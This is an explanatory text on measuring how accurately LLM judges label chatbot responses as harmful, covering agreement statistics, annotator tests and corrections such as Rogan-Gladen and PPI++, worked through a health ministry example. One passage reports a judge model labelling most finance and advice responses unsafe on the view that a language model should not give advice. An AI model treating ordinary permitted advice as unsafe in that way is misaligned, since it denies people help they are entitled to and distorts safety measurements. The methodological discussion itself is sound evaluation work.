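Sensitivity and specificity do show the direction of the judge's errors. The judge flags 36 of the 60 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 0.60 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.71), and labels 133 of the 140 harmless ones as harmless, a specificity of 0.95 (0.90 to 0.98). Youden's J, their sum minus 1, is 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68). A judge that flagged at random would score 0, and a perfect judge would score 1.

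Kappa also depends on how common harm is. This table keeps the judge's sensitivity at 0.60 and its specificity at 0.95:

| Truly harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 94.3% | 0.27 | 0.55 |

As harm gets rarer, the same judge's raw agreement rises, but its kappa falls once fewer than 30% of responses are harmful. A kappa from a test designed to provoke harm is therefore not comparable with one from ordinary requests. J stays the same here only because the harmful responses are equally hard to classify in every row. If the mix of plain and coded prompts changes, J will change.

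Krippendorff's alpha is another chance-corrected measure, and for the 200 responses it is also 0.60. The ministry needs it where Cohen's kappa does not fit, such as when more than two people label each response or different people label different responses. Alpha can also account for the order of scores, treating a 1 confused with a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 confused with a 2. It is mainly useful for measuring how well the raters agree with one another.

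### High agreement on one common label

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports large gaps between raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement (alpha). Six models judged GPT-4o-mini's responses in six languages. Some prompts concerned violence and other obvious harm, while others asked for advice or decisions in fields such as finance. Pairs of judges labelling the safety of English responses in the advice group agreed 73.8% of the time on average, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. In the violence group, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60.

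Most of the judges labelled nearly all the advice safe, so they would often have agreed regardless of what it said. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. This probably explains most of the disagreement, because even if the other five judges always agreed, one judge that differed from them on 80% of responses would lower average pairwise agreement to about 73%. A clearer labelling rule might resolve the disagreement.

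A low alpha does not always mean a bad judge. Command A, one of the six judges, gave the same refusal label across languages 99.9% of the time in the advice group, yet its alpha was 0.00. There were almost no refusals, so the data couldn't show whether the judge would recognise one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement, which seems right. They had no human labels, so their figures measure the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

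### Correlation and constant leniency

If the judge gives scores, researchers often report the correlation between its scores and the raters' scores. Suppose raters score ten responses for harm at 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the judge scores each one two points lower. The correlation is 1, but if a score of 7 or more counts as harmful, the raters find five harmful responses and the judge finds one. Correlation is useful for checking whether the judge ranks responses in the right order. To check a rate, the ministry should turn both sets of scores into labels at the cut-off it will use and fill in the table above.

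### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should choose judges by Youden's J. If the true rate of harmful responses is x, the judge reports:

reported rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When the true rate x rises by one point, the reported rate rises by J points. The ministry's judge would report 21.5% for a chatbot with a true rate of 30% and 16% for one with a true rate of 20%, so a difference of 10 points would shrink to 5.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as J and is easier to explain. It is 0.775 for the ministry's judge.

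One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Kappa and the reported rates follow from their counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Reported rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Collot and colleagues call judge A the better one, although judge B has higher raw agreement. Their argument is good when the goal is to preserve differences between models, but judge B's reported rate is much closer to the truth. In this example, differences between models would be about 25% larger under judge A than under judge B, but judge A's extra false alarms would increase the noise by about the same proportion. The two judges would therefore need about the same number of responses to detect a small difference.

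In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked five models. Selecting by raw agreement did so in 67.5%, and by F1 in 61.7%. The simulated judges' error rates could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so many were far worse than any judge a team would consider. Balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among real candidates.

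Youden's J is a better default than raw agreement or kappa because it does not depend directly on how common harm is. But it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and a health ministry may care more about missed harm than about false alarms, so the ministry should look at sensitivity and specificity separately before it looks at J.

### Why one pooled figure misleads

Suppose half of the 200 responses came from each of two chatbots:

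| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to people | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmful, according to the judge | 22 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 18 of 40 (0.45) |
| Specificity | 76 of 80 (0.95) | 57 of 60 (0.95) |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The second chatbot gives twice as many harmful answers, but the judge rates the two about equally. The pooled sensitivity of 0.60 is wrong for both. Even with so few harmful responses, the 95% intervals for sensitivity don't overlap, running from 0.70 to 0.97 for the first chatbot and from 0.31 to 0.60 for the second.

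Such differences also occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge whether two models had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers (interval 0.28 to 0.49) but 0.09 for Gemma 3's (−0.06 to 0.25), meaning it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference just included zero. Fiedler notes that an interval that includes zero does not prove that the judge treats both models equally.

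The ministry should therefore publish the following for each combination of language and target model:

- the four counts in the table, from which readers can calculate any other statistic
- sensitivity, specificity and J, with 95% intervals
- the rate according to people and according to the judge, on the same responses
- the difference in J between target models, with its interval
- the agreement among the raters

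If the raters labelled several responses to the same prompt, the confidence intervals should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. If a language has only five harmful responses, it is better to report the judge's sensitivity for that language as unknown than to use another language's figure. The same report should also give the judge's sensitivity separately for plain and coded prompts.

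### When the human labels are wrong

So far, we have treated the human labels as correct. Suppose the raters' final labels catch 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly label 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. If 30% of responses are truly harmful, the raters label 30.5% of all responses harmful, but only 27% of all responses are both labelled harmful and truly harmful. Measured against these labels, a perfect judge would have an apparent sensitivity of 27 / 30.5 = 0.89. If only 2% of responses are truly harmful, most of the raters' harmful labels are mistakes, and the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity falls to 0.27. When harm is rare, the ministry should therefore have a second clinician check a random sample of the harmful labels before it concludes that the judge is missing harmful responses.

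When the judge and the raters make the same error, such as missing the same street name, the judge looks more accurate than it is.

Because human labels are imperfect, researchers often compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Zheng and colleagues used this comparison in 2023 to support using models as judges. It is a fair way to tell whether a low score is due to a hard task. If two clinicians agree with each other on only 80% of responses, a judge should not have to agree with either of them on 95%.

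But a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still not be good enough. Suppose each of three raters mislabels 15.5% of the responses at random, which is the judge's error rate in the 200 responses. Any two raters then agree 73.8% of the time, and so do the judge and any one rater. The raters' mistakes mostly fall on different responses, so a majority vote of the three is wrong only 6.5% of the time. The judge's mistakes are mostly missed harm, and running it three times would repeat them, so it could replace one rater on the panel but not all three.

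### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random set of responses. Between 50 and 100 are usually enough.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each response, the researcher calculates what share of the other people chose the judge's label, and what share chose the left-out person's label.
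3. The judge scores a point if its share is at least as high as the left-out person's. The person scores a point if the reverse is true. Both score in a tie.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the person's average score exceeds the judge's by less than a chosen allowance. The suggested allowance is 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers, because a model saves more when it replaces an expert.
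5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Researchers using the test must state in advance how much worse than a person a judge may be. But the suggested allowance is far too large when harm is rare. Suppose three expert clinicians agree on all 200 responses. The ministry's judge is wrong on 15.5% of them, which is within the allowance of 20 points. With 200 responses, it narrowly fails because of statistical uncertainty. With 300 responses in the same proportions, it passes against all three clinicians, although it misses 40% of the harmful responses. If only 10% of responses were harmful, a judge that never flagged anything would pass with 100 responses.

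Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem. In one of their datasets, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, so a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. They correct for this by weighting the responses so that each label counts equally. With this weighting, the ministry's judge fails. It loses to each clinician by 22.5 points, which is the average of its error rates on the two labels (40% and 5%), or 1 minus its balanced accuracy. The judge that never flags anything loses by 50 points.

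In the experiments, at least one model passed on nine of the ten sets of labels, but the results varied within a set. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape. The researchers recommend a separate test for each domain, and the ministry should treat each language as a separate domain.

A newer version of the test doesn't require the same people to label every response. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels per response, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.60, the judge must lower it by less than 0.04. The test is much stricter when people agree. If three clinicians agree on every response, the allowance is zero, and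 the ministry's judge would fail because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.74.

With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). One dataset had independent correct labels to check the test against. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people on that dataset, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for a task with clear answers, in this case naming the object in a picture.

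The test works less well when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by matching the majority, even if its labels differ from those of a smaller group. If most raters come from the capital, a judge that can't recognise the coastal names for drugs may pass easily. The ministry can run the test separately for coastal raters if at least three of them label each response.

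Passing either test means the judge can replace one of these raters. The ministry still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity to know how far the reported rate is from the true rate.

### Responses with more than one reasonable label

Competent raters can also disagree because both labels are reasonable. Suppose the chatbot recommends a dose that is safe for most adults but not for someone with liver disease, and the user has not mentioned any illness. One clinician may call the answer harmful and another harmless, and each may find the other's label reasonable.

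*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters have to pick one label for such items. A cautious clinician may choose "harmful" when in doubt, while the judge chooses "not harmful". They then appear to disagree, though both treat the case as borderline. A judge that treats the case as clear-cut can also match the clinician's label by luck. Single labels cannot distinguish these situations, so the paper proposes asking raters to mark every label that could reasonably apply.

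Across 11 labelling tasks and 8 models, the judge chosen using single human labels sometimes performed as much as 30% worse than the judge chosen by letting raters accept several labels. For toxic online comments, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on single labels, but Mistral Small ranked first when raters could accept several.

That reversal depends on how often raters who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because the original raters of those comments gave only single labels. Among five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the most accurate decisions if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30% or more. The problem is real, but its size will be uncertain until someone collects the missing labels.

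For a yes-or-no label, the ministry can add a third option, "could reasonably be either". In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Suppose the raters mark 20 of the 200 responses as borderline and 48 as clearly harmful, and the judge flags 34 of those 48. Its sensitivity on clear harm is 0.71. The rate of harmful responses in the human labels is 24% if the borderline cases count as harmless and 34% if they count as harmful. The judge's rate of 21.5% is below both, so the judge is too lenient either way. The ministry should publish the figures with and without the borderline cases.

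### Tuning and scoring on different responses

If the ministry adds some of the 24 missed responses to the judge's instructions as examples, it can no longer use those responses to score the judge.

Trying many versions of the instructions on the same 200 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one also makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose the ministry tries 20 versions that each truly catch 60% of harmful responses, and their mistakes are independent. On 60 harmful responses, the highest-scoring version would appear to catch about 72%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Choosing among several judges, or choosing the cut-off for a score, inflates the result in the same way.

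Adding labelled examples to the judge's instructions can help. When Calderon and colleagues added four, two models that had failed their test on a set of summaries passed it. The ministry should take its examples from a development set kept separate from the responses used for scoring. With 300 labelled responses, it could use 100 to improve the judge and 200 to score it, keeping all responses to the same prompt in the same set. It should run the final judge on the 200 only once. If it then changes the instructions again, it will need newly labelled responses to score the new version.

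## Correcting the reported rate with the human labels

The human labels that measure a judge's accuracy can also correct the rate it reports. On the ministry's 200 labelled responses, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, so Youden's J was 0.55. Suppose the ministry drew those 200 at random from a test of 1,200 responses, and the judge flagged 220 of the other 1,000, or 22%. People found 30% of the 200 harmful, so 22% is probably too low.

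The usual margin of error for 220 flags out of 1,000 is 2.6 percentage points, but it accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts, not for the judge's mistakes.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

Let x be the true rate of harmful responses. The judge flags 60% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones, so:

0.22 = 0.60x + 0.05(1 − x)

Solving for x gives 0.17 / 0.55, or 30.9%. In general:

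corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Dividing by J makes up for the judge's tendency to shrink differences, but it also enlarges every error in the numbers above the line, here by a factor of 1.8. The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If s is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ harmful responses, c the specificity, measured on m₀ harmless ones, and p the flagged rate among n further responses, the 95% margin of error is about:

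1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + x² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / J

For the ministry, this is 9.5 points. Just over half of the variance comes from the sensitivity estimate, which is based on only 60 harmful responses.

The correction can also give impossible rates. If the judge had flagged only 4% of the responses, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce, the corrected rate would be −1.8%. Researchers usually report this as zero, but it means that they can't distinguish the rate from zero with these data.

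### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. On the 200 labelled responses, people found 30% harmful and the judge flagged 21.5%, so the judge's rate was 8.5 points too low. Adding 8.5 points to the reported 22% gives 30.5%.

The margin depends on how much the human label minus the judge's label varies from one response to the next. This difference is 1 for the 24 harmful responses the judge missed, −1 for its 7 false alarms and 0 for the other 169, which gives a variance v of 0.148. With m human labels, the margin is:

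1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + v/m) = 5.9 points

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined the method by letting the data decide how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

For the ministry, this is 30% + λ × (22% − 21.5%). As the documentation of the software library ppi_py explains, setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge and returns the human rate. The value that minimises the variance is:

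λ = n / (n + m) × (covariance of the human and judge labels) / (variance of the judge's labels)

Here λ is 0.57, so the estimate is 30.3% with a margin of 5.3 points.

A simpler calculation gives almost the same number. Of the 43 labelled responses that the judge flagged, 36 (84%) were harmful, and of the 157 it did not flag, 24 (15%) were. Applying these shares to the other 1,000 responses gives 0.22 × 84% + 0.78 × 15%, which is also about 30.3%.

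| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 22.0% | 2.6 points, but around the wrong figure |
| Rogan-Gladen | 30.9% | 9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30.5% | 5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 30.3% | 5.3 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 30.0% | 6.4 points |

The corrected estimates are nearly the same, but their margins of error differ. Rogan-Gladen gives a wider margin than the human labels alone. PPI++ gives a margin of 5.3 points, about a point narrower than the human labels alone. The ministry would need about 290 human labels to match that margin without the judge, so using the judge's labels saved it roughly 90 human labels, or ten hours of work.

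### When a judge adds little

The benefit depends on the judge's accuracy and on how common harm is. This table gives the margins, in percentage points, for the same 200 human and 1,000 judge labels in two other cases:

| Method | Same judge, 10% harmful | Better judge (0.90 and 0.98), 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 3.6 | 3.7 |
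| Human labels alone | 4.2 | 6.4 |

With the better judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98), every method beats the human labels alone. With the original judge and rarer harm, ordinary prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than the human labels alone, because it gives the judge's labels full weight regardless of how accurate they are. PPI++ avoids this by reducing that weight, λ. In large samples it is never less precise than the human labels alone, although estimating λ from a few dozen labels adds some noise.

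Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that shows what a judge can contribute at best. Let r² be the squared correlation between the human and judge labels:

r² = J² × x(1 − x) / (p(1 − p))

The most efficient methods, including PPI++, reduce the variance of the human estimate by the fraction r² × n/(n + m). With unlimited judge labels that fraction becomes r², which is therefore also the largest share of the human labels that the judge can save:

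| Truly harmful | Ministry's judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 80% |
| 10% | 29% | 72% |
| 2% | 10% | 42% |

So even a million labels from the ministry's judge could replace at most 38% of the human ones. When harm is rare, most of a judge's flags are false alarms, and its labels can replace a smaller share of the human ones even though J stays the same.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit, which is that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This matters most for newly released models, which may well be better than any available judge. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller. A team that plans to replace 90% of its human labels with a judge's should first check that r² is near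 0.9.

### The case for Rogan-Gladen

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction despite its wide margins, together with an interval that works better in small samples. To calculate the interval, they add one imaginary right label and one imaginary wrong label to each group before calculating the sensitivity and specificity, then shift the interval's centre slightly. For the ministry, the interval runs from 21.5% to 40.9%.

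They tested the correction in simulations with a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, and they ran 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true accuracy levels. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few levels where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

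Lee and colleagues also tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two answers was better, and they used a random 10% of the human votes to correct the win rates of six older models. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

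Their paper also works out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, with accuracy q, and the ministry has many human labels and unlimited judge labels. Then Rogan-Gladen is at least as precise if:

x(1 − x) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

Solving this for q gives the accuracy the judge needs:

| Truly harmful | Accuracy needed on both kinds of response |
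|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 2% | 98% |

Few of the judges described so far would qualify in a low-resource language, and below 85% a judge never qualifies, however common harm is.

### Why other methods are more precise

Rogan-Gladen uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. People found 30% of a random sample harmful, which is good evidence about the rate, but Rogan-Gladen does not use that figure. PPI++ starts from that 30% and adjusts it.

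In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this difference holds generally. If people label a random sample of the responses, then in large samples Rogan-Gladen is less precise than ordinary prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge. Under the same conditions, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

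The gap was also large on human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models, and 10% of the votes served as human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

Chen and colleagues show convincingly that PPI++ uses a weak judge better than Rogan-Gladen does, but in this test leaving the judge out would have worked just as well. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, which would by themselves give intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their labels could add little information.

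Turning a judge's scores into yes-or-no labels loses information. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) instead use the human labels to estimate what label people would give, on average, to responses with each score. If people find 70% of the responses that score 8 harmful, for example, each further response with that score counts as 0.7 of a harmful response. On 9,999 pairs of answers with human preferences, the intervals from this method extended 1.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 13.6 for Rogan-Gladen at its best cut-off.

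That gap is surprisingly large. The judge's J averaged 0.41, and if it erred equally often in both directions, PPI++ with yes-or-no labels should give intervals about 2.4 times narrower than Rogan-Gladen, rather than nine times narrower. The rest of the difference must come from the extra detail in the scores or from something particular to this test. The paper's main benchmark is also weaker evidence about human labels, because it used GPT-5 in place of human raters.

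For small samples, Shen and colleagues instead estimated the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a plausible range. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. When labels were scarce, first grouping responses by the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30%. A 9% reduction narrows the margin of error by less than 5%, so the simpler PPI++ is usually good enough.

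### Dividing the labels

For Rogan-Gladen, Lee and colleagues recommend choosing how many truly harmful and truly harmless responses to label. From a small pilot sample they estimate how often the judge errs on each kind, then aim for:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the ministry this ratio is about 1.25, which means 111 harmless and 89 harmful responses instead of 140 and 60. The margin would fall from 9.5 to about 9.0 points. But nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have read them, so the ministry would have to read about 300 to find 89. The advice is more useful to someone who already has a large labelled collection and only needs to run a new judge on part of it.

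The ministry does know which responses the judge flagged, and can divide the labels between flagged and unflagged ones. The best division gives each group labels in proportion to:

(the group's share of the test) × √(h(1 − h))

where h is the share of the group that is harmful. In the earlier example of sampling by the judge's label, the judge flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, and people found 80% of the flagged and 5% of the unflagged responses harmful. Of 200 labels, the formula assigns 34 to flagged responses and 166 to unflagged ones. The estimated rate of harm is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5%, and its margin is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.2 points when each group gets 100 labels.

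A random sample would include about 20 flagged and 180 unflagged responses, and its margin would also be about 3.6 points if the ministry used PPI++. Random sampling is therefore hard to improve on for estimating a rate. Raters find more harm when they read mostly flagged responses, but most of the uncertainty comes from harm that the judge missed, which is in the unflagged responses.

### When only the true rate changes

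The calculations so far assume that the human labels come from the responses whose rate the ministry wants to report. Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing them for next month's test, the next chatbot or the next language would save a great deal of work, but it would not meet this assumption.

Rogan-Gladen can reuse the old human labels only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot so that only 10% of its answers are harmful, and the judge still catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 10.5% of the new responses. Rogan-Gladen then gives (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 10%, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference adds the old difference of 8.5 points between the human and judge rates and gives 19%. PPI++ is even further off, at about 24%, because it starts from the old human rate of 30%.

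Lee and colleagues showed the same thing in simulations where the true rate was 50% in the test and between 25% and 75% in the human-labelled set. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan, who propose a competing method, confirmed this on the human preference data. When the true rate was 51% in the test but 30% or 70% in the labelled set, their method was off by 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

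The two sides of this dispute address different cases. PPI++ is better when people label a random part of the test itself, while Rogan-Gladen is better when the labels come from elsewhere and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. That last condition is much harder to meet than it sounds, because sensitivity and specificity depend on which responses are harmful as well as on the judge. An improved chatbot will probably have stopped making its most obvious mistakes first, which are the ones a judge catches most easily.

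### Reusing error rates for another target model

Fiedler calculated what happens when the judge's errors do change. If the ministry corrects one chatbot's rate with error rates measured on another's responses, the result will be wrong by:

(x × change in sensitivity − (1 − x) × change in specificity) / J

Here x is the true rate for the chatbot being corrected, each change is that chatbot's value minus the borrowed one, and J is the borrowed value. Because the formula divides by J, the same mismatch causes twice as large an error in the corrected rate when J is 0.4 as when it is 0.8. More human labels from the first chatbot do not help, because they only make the estimates of the wrong chatbot's error rates more precise.

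The two chatbots whose responses made up the 200 are an example. The judge caught 90% of the first one's harmful answers but only 45% of the second one's, and the pooled sensitivity was 0.60. If it flags further responses at the same rates as before, the results are:

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 40% |
| Flagged by the judge | 22% | 21% |
| Corrected with the pooled error rates | 30.9% | 29.1% |
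| Corrected with its own error rates | 20% | 40% |

The pooled correction leaves the chatbots in the wrong order and nearly doubles the false gap between them.

Fiedler found a worse case with real models. Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and its J was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 points, but by the judge's raw labels it was 11.5 points behind. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5's answers for both models, it was 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 34.1. The correction increased the error from 16.3 to 26.6 points, and the interval wrongly ruled out any lead for Gemma 3.

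Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead. PPI++, with half as many labels for each model, put Gemma 3 ahead by 13.7 points (4.2 to 22.4). With all the labels for both models, it put Gemma 3 ahead by 13.3 points (8.2 to 18.5). That estimate has the right sign, but its interval excludes the true difference. All these estimates used the same division of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, so an unlucky division could explain the error.

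A similar J for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the same judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, a difference well within the margin of error. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are nearly tied, a small difference in how the judge treats them can determine which one seems better.

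### Reusing error rates for another language

The same formula applies to languages, although Fiedler tested only different target models. In the earlier comparison of English and Swahili, the true rate was 10% in both languages and the judge's specificity was 0.95 in both, but its sensitivity was 0.80 in English and 0.50 in Swahili. The judge flags 9.5% of the Swahili responses. If the ministry corrects this with the English error rates, it gets:

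(0.095 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 6.0%

The uncorrected rate was only half a point too low, because missed harm and false alarms almost cancelled out. The borrowed correction removed the false alarms but didn't add back enough of the missed harm. This left the rate 4 points too low, so it would have been better to publish the uncorrected rate.

An error in the specificity can distort the corrected rate even more when harm is rare. At a true rate of 10%, a change in specificity affects the corrected rate nine times as much as an equal change in sensitivity. If the judge's specificity in Swahili were 0.90 instead of 0.95, with everything else the same as in English, the corrected rate would be 16% instead of 10%. If its sensitivity were 5 points lower instead, the corrected rate would be 9.3%. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for methods that assume a value for the judge's error rates, and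 show that having the judge label more responses does not remove the resulting bias.

A ministry with a small budget could therefore first check whether the judge flags harmless responses more often in Swahili than in English. This check is also the cheapest, because harmless responses are plentiful. It does not justify reusing the English sensitivity, though, because the judge may still miss a larger share of harmful responses in Swahili.

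### Reusing error rates for another prompt author

In the example of the model that avoids coded language, the judge caught 81% of the harmful answers to its own prompts but only 54% of the harmful answers to real requests, and it raised no false alarms. It flagged 11.8% of the responses to real requests, but 22% were actually harmful. Correcting with the sensitivity measured on the judge's own prompts gives 11.8 / 0.81, or about 14.5%. The ministry would have paid for human labels and applied a standard correction, and its estimate would still be 7.5 points too low.

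Neither the judge nor the language has changed here, and both sets of labels could be perfect. What changed was the mix of plain and coded prompts. The remedy is to correct each type separately. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers to plain prompts and 40% of those to coded ones, whoever wrote them. It flags 9% of the responses to real plain requests and 16% of those to real coded ones:

- plain: 9% / 0.90 = 10%
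- coded: 16% / 0.40 = 40%
- combined: 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 40% = 22%

Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for other features that affect a judge, such as the length of a response. It works only if someone, here a native speaker, can sort the prompts by type, and if the labelled sample contains enough harmful answers to each type. A random sample of 200 responses to the model's own prompts would include about 10 responses to coded prompts, about 4 of them harmful, which is far too few to measure a sensitivity of 0.40. Raters would have to label responses to coded prompts that people wrote instead.

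There may also be differences nobody thought to sort by. Landesberg and Narayan propose checking a borrowed correction by labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new target or setting and testing whether the average error is zero. In their benchmark, the correction passed this check for three systems and failed it for one that deliberately gave unhelpful answers. The corrected judge overrated that system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

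A check like this can catch large failures, but it can't confirm that a correction is accurate to within a few points. For a judge like the ministry's, the margin on the average error would be about 10 points with 50 labels and 5 points with 200. Once the ministry has 200 new labels, it can use them directly in PPI++ and doesn't need the borrowed error rates.

### Choosing what to do

The ministry should choose its method before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick whichever estimate it likes best. It can make the choice in this order, separately for each chatbot and language:

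1. **Check where the human labels come from.** If they are a random sample of the responses whose rate the ministry wants to report, use PPI++. If the ministry drew the labels with unequal probabilities, it must also use the weights.
2. **Compare the PPI++ margin with the margin from the human labels alone.** If the judge narrows it by less than about a tenth, report the human rate, which is easier to explain and does not depend on the judge. Do the same if the sample contains only a handful of harmful responses, and use an exact interval. With 4 harmful responses out of 200, for example, it runs from about 0.5% to 5%.
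3. **If the labels come from another test, borrow the error rates only if nothing but the true rate is likely to have changed.** Use Rogan-Gladen, correct each type of prompt separately, and label at least a small new sample as a check. Do not borrow across languages, or from model-written prompts to real ones, without measuring the errors again.
4. **Discard the judge's labels if the interval for J includes zero.** Rogan-Gladen would then divide by a number that might be zero, and PPI++ would give the judge almost no weight. A different judge or a clearer labelling rule may help, but a different formula will not.
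5. **If there are no suitable human labels and no budget for any, publish the judge's figure as the share of responses it flagged, not as the rate of harm.** A correction based on guessed error rates would only make that figure look more reliable.

Comparing chatbots requires human labels for each one's responses. If the budget covers only 200 labels, labeling 100 responses from each of two chatbots is better than labeling 200 from one.
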